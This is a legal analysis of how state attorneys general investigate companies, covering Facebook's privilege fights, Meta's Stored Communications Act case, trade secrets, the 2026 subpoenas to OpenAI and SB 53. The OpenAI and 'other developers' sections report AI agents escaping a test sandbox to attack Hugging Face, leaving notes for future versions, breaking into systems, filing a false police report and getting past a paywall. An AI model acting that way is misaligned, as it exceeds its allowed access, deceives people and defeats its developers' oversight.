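Retaliation is the more promising claim for a company that has criticised an official or taken a public position the official dislikes. The company has to identify its protected speech, words or acts by the official that connect the investigation to that speech, and something specific that changed as a result. Partners or customers who left because of the demand would make useful witnesses, since even Henderson would count their departure. Motive is the hardest part to prove. Exxon pointed to a press conference and years of activists' plans, but lost because the officials' remarks were consistent with a sincere suspicion of fraud.

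A company with no speech claim may have a better chance of resisting a subpoena under state law. In 2024 Rokita sent CIDs to several organisations with some connection to immigrants, including the packaging company Berry Global. Neither Berry Global nor a Haitian community centre responded, so he petitioned a state court to enforce the demands. In October 2025 the judge refused, finding that the CIDs did not meet even Indiana's low standard. Rokita appealed.

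## Facebook's privilege claims and its users' posts: what a company can withhold

A company that cannot get an investigative subpoena cancelled may still be able to withhold some of the documents it covers. It can claim that they are confidential legal work, that federal law protects its users' messages, or that they contain trade secrets. Facebook took the claim about legal work to the highest court in Massachusetts in 2021 and, renamed Meta, took the claim about users' messages to the highest court in the District of Columbia in 2023. Neither court let the company refuse outright, but the Massachusetts ruling protects much of what a company's lawyers think and write.

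### An investigation run by lawyers

In March 2018, after the press reported on Cambridge Analytica, Facebook hired the law firm Gibson Dunn to find out whether other apps had misused its users' data. The lawyers designed the investigation and hired forensic consultants, and up to 300 experts worked on it at a time. They screened millions of apps, looked more closely at the risky ones, and questioned, audited or suspended developers. According to Business Insurance's *Court reverses order requiring Facebook to disclose app records*, Facebook suspended 69,000 apps, mostly because their developers did not cooperate, and identified about 10,000 that might have misused data.

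Massachusetts Attorney General Maura Healey was investigating the same problem under the state consumer protection law she had used against Exxon. California's 2019 petition against Facebook sought executives' email, but Healey mainly wanted the results of the company's own investigation. Facebook had given her office a detailed description of how that investigation worked, and in November 2018 she sent the company a civil investigative demand that reused wording from that description.

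Six of Healey's requests ended up in court. The first five were for lists of apps, with basic facts about some of them, such as their developers and how many people had installed them. One list covered 6,000 apps with large numbers of users. Another covered apps in categories that Facebook considered risky based on its "past investigative experience". The others covered apps that outsiders or other Facebook teams had reported, and apps that had been through a background check or a technical review. Healey said she would accept a spreadsheet. Her sixth request was for all of Facebook's internal communications about many of these apps.

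Facebook named every app it had suspended and produced at least 15,000 documents, but it refused to give Healey the rest. She petitioned to enforce the CID in August 2019, and a trial judge, Brian Davis, ruled mostly in her favour in January 2020. Facebook failed to get his order put on hold, so it handed over app records under a protective order while it appealed.

On appeal, Healey argued that Facebook had lost its objections by never asking a court to modify the CID or set it aside. The Supreme Judicial Court had held in 1989 that a company waives its objections if it only sends the attorney general a letter of refusal. In *Attorney General vs. Facebook, Inc* (2021), Justice Scott Kafker declined to apply that rule to a company that had negotiated, explained its privilege claims and answered the requests it considered proper. He wrote that punishing Facebook for this could discourage cooperation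 and produce more lawsuits. Other recipients in Massachusetts would still be safer filing a request to modify or set aside a CID on time.

### Communications and facts

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It applies to companies as well as individuals. The privilege exists so that clients will tell their lawyers everything, but courts interpret it narrowly because it keeps evidence out of an investigation. A company that claims the privilege has to prove that it applies.

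Attorney-client privilege covers what a client told a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails Facebook's lawyers that an app copied two million profiles, the state cannot demand the email. It can still ask Facebook how many profiles the app copied. The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), where it protected employees' answers to questions from company lawyers but left the government free to question the same employees.

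Kafker held that the privilege did not cover Healey's first five requests, because Facebook could answer them with lists, without handing over any communications. The sixth request covered privileged communications, including many between Facebook and Gibson Dunn. It also covered emails between employees who were not lawyers, dating back to April 2014, four years before the investigation began. Kafker therefore upheld the trial judge's order that Facebook prepare a privilege log, a list of withheld documents that lets the other side challenge each claim. During the appeal, Facebook had produced one log that covered 40,108 documents by category and another with 947 entries.

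### What the lawyers' work revealed

Facebook had more success with the work product doctrine, which covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. The doctrine can protect a consultant's report even if no lawyer discussed it with the client. Its purpose is to keep one side from taking the other's preparation, but the other side can obtain some protected material if it needs it badly enough.

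Judge Davis had found that the doctrine did not apply because the app investigation continued Facebook's ordinary policing of its platform. Facebook already had a team, generally not led by lawyers, that had taken action against about 370,000 apps in 2017. Kafker disagreed because the new investigation used outside lawyers and experts, had its own methods, and focused on past violations. Facebook was also defending at least 55 lawsuits by the end of 2018.

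Kafker also noted that Facebook learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but did not begin such an investigation until press coverage in 2018 made lawsuits almost certain. Oddly, this delay helped the company, since it was evidence that Facebook was now investigating because of litigation.

The harder question was how much protection the lists deserved. Lawyers' impressions, conclusions and legal theories are opinion work product, which a court will order a company to disclose only in very unusual circumstances. Everything else is fact work product, which the other side can get if it has a substantial need for it and could not obtain the equivalent without undue hardship.

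Facebook argued that the lists were opinion work product because its lawyers had chosen the criteria that produced them. The argument has some force, since a list of what a lawyer decided to examine can show what worries the lawyer. Kafker accepted that a purely factual document can sometimes reveal a lawyer's thinking, but asked whether these lists would reveal anything meaningful that Facebook had not already disclosed. Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that the company was investigating every app with access to large amounts of data. Facebook had also described its background checks and technical reviews to the public and given Healey more detail about its methods, so the names of 6,000 popular apps would add little.

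The list based on "past investigative experience" was different, because it might show how the lawyers had assessed legal risk. Answers to Healey's question about the basis for each report or concern that an app had misused data might also show this. Kafker sent the case back to Davis to compare the requests with Facebook's earlier disclosures and decide which material was opinion. Davis could inspect the records privately, since Facebook had already begun producing them.

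Kafker decided that Healey could have all the fact work product, because only Facebook had the data and platform knowledge needed to find the suspect apps. Her office would have needed years and a great deal of public money to recreate the work. A company could more easily protect an investigation based on a few interviews, because the attorney general could question the same people.

A company that investigates itself through its lawyers can protect their analysis and its communications with them, but the state can still obtain the underlying facts. The same distinction would apply to a developer whose lawyers review an AI incident. A company also has to be careful about what it discloses during the investigation. Kafker refused to penalise Facebook for cooperating informally, but the descriptions it gave Healey while cooperating weakened its claim to opinion work product.

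### When an investigation is also good business

Companies rarely investigate themselves for legal reasons alone. They also want to fix the product and reassure customers. Under Kafker's test, work product protection covers a document the company prepared because it expected litigation, even if the main purpose was a business one, unless the company would have prepared it anyway.

Six months later, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a very similar test to the same investigation and reached the opposite result. Facebook users suing over Cambridge Analytica had asked for the investigation's records. According to the court's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2023), Corley inspected twenty of the withheld documents and decided that Facebook would have carried out the investigation without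 any lawsuits. The company had told the public that it was removing bad actors and restoring trust, and Corley wrote that its claim of a purely legal purpose could be true only if those statements were lies. She still allowed Facebook to withhold requests for legal advice and its lawyers' edits.

Corley's account of Facebook's motives is more convincing. Once Zuckerberg had promised Congress an investigation, it is hard to imagine Facebook abandoning it even if every lawsuit had disappeared. The disagreement made little practical difference for the lists of apps, since Kafker let Healey have the factual part anyway, but it matters much more for reports and discussions among employees.

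The records that Facebook produced in California include a memo citing estimates that an app from the software company MicroStrategy, which about 50,000 people had installed, could reach the data of 16 to 20 million. They also include a 2019 email chain about suspending apps, in which an employee asked for a "revenue impact analysis". That email contains no legal advice, and an attorney general who suspects that a company puts money before its promises would want to see it.

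Facebook kept resisting after Corley's ruling. It argued that she had implicitly excused it from producing employees' emails, and she told its lawyers that this was "not how it works". In February 2023 the judge in charge of the case found that Facebook and Gibson Dunn had acted in bad faith on this and other matters, and ordered them to pay the plaintiffs $925,078.51. The sum is small for Facebook, which may have gained more from nearly three years of delay.

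Federal courts in California apply attorney-client privilege to emails that mix legal and business advice only if legal advice was the primary purpose, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has explained. In *Facebook, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al*, a judge considered messages that merely described a factual investigation supervised by lawyers, and treated them as work product rather than privileged communications. An opponent may be able to obtain work product by showing a need for it. A state court enforcing a subpoena would apply its own state's privilege rules, so these federal decisions are only a guide. In state or federal court, a company can improve its position by keeping its ordinary safety or compliance reviews separate from its lawyers' analysis, and by not presenting the legal investigation to the public as a service to customers.

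Massachusetts settled its Cambridge Analytica claims in August 2026, more than five years after Kafker's decision. The claims were a small part of a $17.1 billion agreement between Meta and a coalition of states, mostly over harm to young people. If the court approved the agreement, Massachusetts would receive at least $366 million, including money for those claims, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

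Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, calculated that 46 states and two territories would share about $459 million for the Cambridge Analytica claims. In return, they would give up even claims based on facts they do not yet know. Kint, who heads a trade association of digital publishers, objected that a settlement is no substitute for a full account of what happened. Some of that account had already emerged in private litigation. According to Kint, the litigation revealed an internal report on the app investigation, which Meta had fought to keep sealed, showing that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia and Iran had had access to user data.

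### Users' posts and the Stored Communications Act

Karl Racine, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, used much the same legal theory against Facebook that Ken Paxton had used against Twitter. But Racine made the opposite complaint, that Facebook left up vaccine misinformation it claimed to be removing. By August 2021 the company was saying that it had removed 20 million items and more than 3,000 accounts, pages and groups under its Covid policies.

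Racine subpoenaed documents sufficient to identify every group, page and account that had broken Facebook's policy on vaccines, who was behind each one, what the violation was and how the company had responded. His office later limited the demand to public posts and posts in nominally private groups that had spread so widely they were effectively public.

Meta based its main objection on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986. Congress passed it out of concern that emails might lose Fourth Amendment protection because they pass through, and are stored on, another company's computers. Section 2702 forbids a provider from disclosing the contents of its users' communications, with nine exceptions, including the user's consent. Section 2703 lets the government compel disclosure even when no exception applies. The government needs a warrant for contents stored for 180 days or less.

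Meta conceded that people who post publicly consent to disclosure, so the Stored Communications Act allowed it to comply with the subpoena. It argued that it could also refuse, because section 2703 says that the government may require disclosure "only pursuant to a warrant". Judge Joshua Deahl rejected this reading in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (2023). He reasoned that section 2703 gives the government an additional power for cases where section 2702 forbids disclosure, and that an ordinary subpoena is enough once consent removes that ban.

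Deahl's court had already enforced a criminal defendant's subpoena to Facebook on this reasoning. If Meta were right, a private person could compel the company to produce a public post, but the government could not. Deahl also pointed out that Meta's reading gave users no protection, because Meta alone would decide whether to comply.

The ruling does not help an attorney general obtain private messages. Without consent or another exception, the government still has to satisfy section 2703. For messages older than 180 days, the act's text allows a subpoena with notice to the user, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for old emails too. Because a warrant requires probable cause of a crime, an attorney general in a civil consumer investigation can seldom get users' private messages from the provider.

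Deahl questioned Meta's concession about consent in a separate opinion. Facebook had taken down the posts at issue, and he doubted that someone who once posted publicly has agreed to disclosure forever. He would still have ruled against Meta because he thought the act did not cover public posts. The court did not decide whether it does. A future subpoena recipient could therefore contest consent for deleted posts, but it would have to persuade a court that the act covers them.

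### The First Amendment objection

Meta also argued that the subpoena would chill its own speech and that of its users. Deahl explained that *Morton Salt*'s lenient test applies unless the recipient shows such a chilling effect. If the recipient does, the state must show that its demand is substantially related to an important interest, and must tailor the demand narrowly.

In arguing about its own speech, Meta compared itself to a newspaper whose editorial notes the state had demanded. Deahl replied that Meta had published its policies and advertised how well it enforced them. If a newspaper did that, an investigator could check whether its claims were true without telling it what to print. Meta also said it was not accusing the District of bad faith, so Deahl had no retaliation claim to consider, unlike in the case Media Matters won against Paxton two years later.

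Meta's argument for its users was stronger. It said that people would avoid controversial subjects if the government could obtain a list of users whose posts had broken a misinformation policy. Deahl doubted this, because the users had already posted publicly under their own names. That is a good answer about their opinions but a less complete one about the list, which would also show the government whom Facebook had judged to be spreading misinformation, and the users had not published that themselves.

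The court avoided the problem by assuming that the stricter test applied and finding that the District met it. Preventing deception is an important interest, and Meta could not dismiss its figures as slogans because they were specific enough to check. Meta suggested that the District could manage with totals or anonymised data, much as New York had initially accepted coded data from Airbnb. Deahl found this insufficient because some of Meta's statements concerned repeat offenders and named individuals. The trial judge's order required Meta to provide only the identities that users had shown in their public posts, so it did not have to unmask anyone. The court upheld the order enforcing the subpoena.

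### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as a formula or the details of a ranking algorithm. An attorney general does not compete with the company, so giving the office a trade secret does little harm if the office keeps it confidential. Most companies that object on trade-secret grounds therefore negotiate who may see the documents, and then produce them. The Massachusetts case against Facebook involved privilege claims, but the courts also used a protective order and sealed filings for the sensitive material.

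Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. The code's privileges apply in investigations where an official can compel testimony, so a company can cite section 1060 against the attorney general, though the fraud exception will often favour an office investigating deception. Section 11183 of the state's Government Code makes it a misdemeanor for an investigating officer to reveal confidential business information from subpoenaed records, except in listed circumstances such as court testimony.

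In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a private lawsuit over an allegedly defective tyre, a state appeals court explained how section 1060 works. The plaintiffs wanted the company's rubber formulas. Once the company had shown that these were trade secrets, the plaintiffs had to explain specifically why they needed them to prove their case. If they did, the company would have to explain why a protective order was not enough. The plaintiffs' expert had not explained why he needed the formulas, so the company could withhold them. An attorney general should therefore be ready to explain why a summary or results would not answer the question under investigation.

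In New York, a judge can attach conditions to a subpoena, including limits on who sees a document. The state's Freedom of Information Law lets the public request records that the attorney general holds, but section 87(2)(d) of the Public Officers Law exempts trade secrets and also exempts other commercial information if its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. A company can request this exemption when it submits the records. The exemption does not stop the attorney general from using the records in a lawsuit, so a company with sensitive files should also negotiate for advance notice of any court filing, to allow time to ask the judge to seal them.

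## The 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI

In 2026, attorneys general used these powers on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. New York subpoenaed the company in June on behalf of a large coalition, followed by Alabama in August and California at the end of September. New York mostly wanted to know how ChatGPT treats its users, while Alabama and California were investigating an experiment with unreleased models that ended in a break-in at another company. Consumer protection law is well suited to New York's kind of inquiry and much less suited to the other, but by mid-November California had filed a lawsuit based partly on that law.

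### New York and the 42-state coalition

New York Attorney General Letitia James served her subpoena on June 12. Early reports differed on how many states were behind it. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) mentioned "several", while *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) counted 42 and called the investigation the broadest of its kind against an AI company. In a multistate investigation, one office usually serves the demand and negotiates for the others. This spares the company from answering dozens of separate subpoenas, but each state can still sue under its own law.

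The topics, which Feedbagel's *State attorneys general investigate OpenAI over data handling, advertising, and consumer practices* takes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, included:

- advertising;
- how OpenAI keeps users engaged and brings them back;
- how it handles consumer data and health data;
- how it treats minors and older people;
- sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

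Investigators also wanted product road maps and material from OpenAI's testing and safety teams, according to Hoodline (2026), which relied on reporters who had reviewed the subpoena. A developer can measure sycophancy, for example, before release by giving a model prompts in which the user is mistaken or distressed and counting how often the model agrees. An attorney general would learn from the results how much the company knew about the problem when it released the model. Investigators could also compare the results with the engagement figures. If flattery kept people talking to ChatGPT, an email in which staff weighed sycophancy against engagement would be as useful to James as the "revenue impact analysis" in Facebook's files was to the people suing Facebook.

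Four months earlier, in February, New York's section 349 began to let the attorney general act against abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. The change made the law better suited to this inquiry, because a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager into using it for hours might count as abusive even if OpenAI never made a false statement about it. James would still have to show that OpenAI took unreasonable advantage of users, and the company's own tests are an obvious place to look for evidence.

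Days before the subpoena, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Companies selling shares generally have to tell investors about serious legal risks, so an open investigation by 42 states gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate or settle. The planned sale also gives New York another possible line of inquiry, because the Martin Act covers what a company tells investors. The reported topics concern users, but Schneiderman's Exxon investigation shows that an office can change its theory as it receives documents.

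On June 1, without waiting for other states, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of marketing a product that had caused real-world harm. He relied on Florida's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and on common law. In the complaint, the state claimed personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It alleged everything else "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but did not witness. An attorney general who subpoenas a company before suing may be able to base more of the complaint on the company's own records.

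### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models without their usual safeguards could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test, according to KQED.

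OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. In a blog post, it wrote that the incident showed a need for stronger protections during evaluations and better "monitoring during internal testing". This admission gave attorneys general a starting point for asking how OpenAI had monitored its testing before the incident.

About two weeks later, 15 attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa wrote to Altman. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their demand that OpenAI keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, including the use of other accounts or services. They also told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition believed that OpenAI might have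 violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

The letter was not a subpoena, and the attorneys general could not have stopped the tests without going to court. The preservation demand mattered more because it put OpenAI on notice that investigations were likely, so the company could no longer safely delete its records. The letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites a news report that the agents took thousands of individual actions across many short-lived sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run untrusted software. If OpenAI's engineers routinely deleted those sandboxes and their logs, an investigator who waited six months might find little evidence left, even if no one had meant to destroy it.

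### Alabama's sixteen requests

Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, had joined the letter, and on August 20 he followed it with a subpoena of his own. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* cites a single source of authority, section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Code, and describes the matter as an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Marshall gave OpenAI until 10 a.m. on September 14 to deliver its answers and documents to his office in Montgomery. Most of the sixteen requests concern testing in some way:

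| Subject | Requests | What Alabama wants |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1 | Every employee, officer and agent involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it |
| The intrusion and the test | 2, 3, 4, 10 | All documents about both; every system, account and credential involved; how OpenAI found out; records showing who suffered harm |
| Safety measures | 5, 6 | A detailed description of the precautions taken in that testing, with the related documents |
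| The pre-release model | 7 | All materials relating to it |
| Internal concerns | 8, 9 | Everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and the related documents |
| Other incidents | 11, 12, 13, 15 | Other cases of models breaking into systems or using exposed credentials, and notes that models apparently left for future versions of themselves |
| Evaluation policies and practice | 14, 16 | Policies and oversight meant to keep evaluations safe, concerns that these were missing, and all materials on tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking |

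Marshall sent OpenAI far fewer requests than Jim Hood sent Google, but they are broad. Half of them are not limited to the July intrusion, and none has a start date. Request 8 would cover an engineer's 2021 complaint about the testing of a model that OpenAI has since retired. The definitions broaden the requests further. A document "relates to" a subject if it is relevant to it in any way, and OpenAI must read "and" and "or" so as "to render these Requests as broad as possible". Lawyers often write definitions like this to close loopholes, but OpenAI could easily quote the phrase to a judge when arguing that the subpoena is excessive.

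Marshall's lawyers based several requests on published accounts. They defined the intrusion by reference to OpenAI's blog post and a technical timeline from Hugging Face, and specified the date of each version, presumably in case the pages were edited. Request 13 quotes a Reuters report about the notes that models left, and requests 15 and 16 quote OpenAI's post. Maura Healey similarly reused Facebook's description of its own app investigation in Massachusetts. Quoting published accounts makes it hard for the company to claim that it does not understand a request. Unfortunately, a frank incident report, which benefits other developers and the public, can also supply the wording for the next subpoena.

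One instruction could make the subpoena more like a reporting duty. Under it, OpenAI "should supplement" its first answer if it later obtains responsive documents. Requests 11 and 12 cover other incidents in which a model uses credentials it has found or enters a system without permission. Together, these provisions suggest that OpenAI should tell Alabama about new incidents as they happen, for as long as the investigation lasts. Marshall would thus get a version of the incident reporting that California's SB 53 requires by statute, but through an instruction on the subpoena's fifth page rather than a law with defined terms and deadlines.

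OpenAI can withhold privileged material, but it must log each document's author and recipients and the reason for withholding it. This will matter if lawyers directed the company's review of the incident. ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Subpoenas OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack Investigation* reported that OpenAI planned to publish a technical report after its internal review. When a company publishes information about its own investigation, it has a harder time arguing that related facts would reveal its lawyers' thinking, as happened to Facebook in Massachusetts.

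The subpoena also includes an affidavit for OpenAI to return, in which the signer swears that the company has withheld nothing except on grounds of privilege. The form does not allow objections based on trade secrets or cost, so a company that negotiated a narrower search would have to negotiate a different affidavit as well.

Marshall announced the subpoena on August 24 and called the incident an "AI lab leak". His stated aim was to find out whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" had violated consumer protection laws and posed a continuing risk to people in the state (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). He did not identify any Alabamian harmed by the intrusion. In Request 10 he asks who suffered damage, possibly to find one.

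### California's subpoena

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, and announced the subpoena the next day. By then more incidents had come to light, and the investigation had widened. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an investigation of "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they posed. He presumably acted under section 11180 of the Government Code, which his office used against Facebook.

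Bonta also had leverage that Marshall and James lacked. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have special powers over nonprofits. They spent months reviewing its restructuring plan. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that during the review they met the company's lawyers and then warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers. When Bonta cleared the restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments. These included an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico.

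A subpoena obtains information but does not require a company to test its models in any particular way. A company that signs a binding agreement accepts duties that the attorney general can enforce without having to show that anybody deceived a consumer. Investigators can also use the agreement to decide what to request. Bonta can demand the committee's records on the experimental models to see whether it reviewed those models before the July test. OpenAI might answer that the committee's job was to review models before release, in which case the dispute would depend on the agreement's wording.

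### What OpenAI handed over

On November 16, 47 days after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "thwarted" the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas (Bonta had evidently served more than one) with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. Those communications described selected incidents in general terms. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

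If that is accurate, the state still lacked the evidence it most needed, which was the test logs and engineers' messages that would show what happened and who knew. A message to an outsider shows only what OpenAI was willing to tell that person. OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Depending on what the company counts as losing control, that figure could combine serious break-ins with brief lapses that harmed nobody. Bonta could judge how alarming it is only from the details that he says OpenAI withheld.

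OpenAI disputes that it has refused to cooperate. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Facebook had a similar dispute with Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, in 2019, but Facebook could point to hundreds of thousands of documents. A few dozen redacted messages would be a small response even for a first instalment, although six weeks is a short time to search a large company's files.

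Becerra asked a court to enforce his subpoenas against Facebook and Amazon. Bonta instead sued OpenAI, which gave him access to discovery but also lets OpenAI demand documents from him and ask the judge to dismiss the case. He had to commit to a theory before seeing most of the evidence, whereas New York gathered its evidence against Exxon before suing.

As of early December, the California case was less than three weeks old. New York's investigation was six months old, which is not long for an inquiry of its size.

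### Demands on other developers

States were investigating AI developers before the OpenAI subpoenas. In January 2026 California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over nonconsensual sexual images made with its model Grok. Within days he sent the company a letter ordering it to stop the creation and distribution of such images and of child sexual abuse material. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) said the practices violated California's civil laws and noted that child sexual abuse material is a crime. The case was more conventional because the alleged harm came from what a released product did for its users.

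Other developers have had incidents closer to OpenAI's. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They allege that AI models tried to hack a university library and got into an Australian government health database. According to sources cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic's models were responsible for two of the incidents, in which they made a false report to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. One of the nonprofits' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who subpoenaed First Choice when he was New Jersey's attorney general. As a private lawyer he can no longer issue investigative subpoenas, so his clients had to sue before asking for documents.

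An attorney general could send Anthropic most of Marshall's requests after changing the names and dates. Bonta said in September that he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Federal investigators may act before the states do. Duball noted reports from the day before Bonta announced his subpoena that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

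OpenAI would have a hard time arguing, as Exxon did, that the states were singling it out for political reasons. Marshall, Bird and Uthmeier are Republicans, while James and Bonta are Democrats. Their agreement makes a shared political grudge unlikely, though some of their demands could still be unreasonable.

### Is a test a trade practice?

Attorneys general rely on consumer protection law mainly because they already have it. Every state has a version, with broad terms and usually the power to investigate. An office can use it on a new technology without waiting for the legislature. The voters who elect most attorneys general are also consumers, so an official who sues a chatbot company under this law does not have to explain why the office is involved.

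An attorney general's subpoena has the strongest legal basis when it concerns a product the company sells and the company's claims about it. The topics in New York's subpoena meet both conditions. People use ChatGPT, OpenAI advertises it, and testing records are evidence of what the company knew about a product on the market. Healey similarly used Exxon's climate research as evidence of what Exxon knew about its products.

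Alabama's investigation is harder to fit into this pattern because the suspected wrong is the test itself. OpenAI was not offering the experimental models to customers, and Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, which is not a usual form of consumer harm. Marshall's announcement referred to the safety of OpenAI's "products", but a model still being tested is not obviously a product. If a car maker's prototype damaged a neighbour's property during a test, the company would have done something wrong, but few people would call it a deceptive trade practice.

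Attorneys general can try to connect a test to commerce in several ways. Bonta has used OpenAI's own assurances. He alleges that the company told users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it was breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had already escaped. On this theory, the assurances are the deceptive practice, and the testing records are evidence of whether they were true. This is the most reliable approach, because courts accepted the same comparison between public statements and internal facts in the cases against Exxon and Meta. However, a developer that made no public claims about its test environments would be much less exposed, which gives developers a reason to say nothing about them.

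An attorney general could also call the testing unfair, because the people whose systems were at risk could not reasonably avoid that risk. New York's amended section 349 might allow this, since the injured party can now be a business like Hugging Face. Alabama would need a similar basis in its own statute. California could also use its Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another law as unfair competition. If a break-in by an AI agent violated a law against unauthorised computer access, California might not need to prove deception, but it could still have to show that OpenAI was responsible for its agents' actions.

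Besides his consumer-law claim, Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably endangers the community. A nuisance claim requires no customer, sale or advertisement, so it fits what happened in July better than consumer law does. His decision to include it suggests he saw the weakness in treating an internal test as a business practice. The first page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, so he does not appear to be suing for breach of the 2025 agreement.

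These weaknesses matter less for a subpoena than for a lawsuit, because under decisions such as *Anheuser-Busch* an attorney general can investigate on a theory that is merely arguable. Bonta has now sued, so he has to prove his theory. OpenAI can ask whether anyone who paid for ChatGPT cared how the company isolated its experiments. New York lost to Exxon after no investor testified that the company had deceived them. California has an easier test to meet, because it has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but the state's lawyers will probably still want a customer who believed what OpenAI said about its sandboxes.

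## The testing records that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Consumer protection law is poorly suited to investigating an internal test, but California and New York have passed laws about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws make the general subpoena statutes easier to use against a developer, though neither gives the attorney general a new power to demand documents.

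### What a developer has to write, publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, including any later fine-tuning. Models trained with less computing power are not covered, however capable they are. A company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the testing duties apply only to large frontier developers.

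New York copied most of this text, including the definitions, into the State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced the original RAISE Act. Both laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Tests for sycophancy, which interested New York in its OpenAI investigation, would normally fall outside both laws.

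A large frontier developer has to produce four kinds of document:

- A safety framework, published on its website. It describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must comply with the framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.
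- A transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, published no later than its release. It summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a model.
- Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the developer sends to a state office in confidence.
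- Reports of critical safety incidents, sent to the same office.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need to include only basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

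This retention duty covers only what the developer redacted from a published document. A developer that condenses six months of testing into a two-page summary has redacted nothing, so neither law requires it to keep the prompts, logs and scores behind the summary. If the developer promised in its framework to keep them, deleting them would violate the framework. But the developer writes the framework and can make its commitments vague, which makes them harder to violate.

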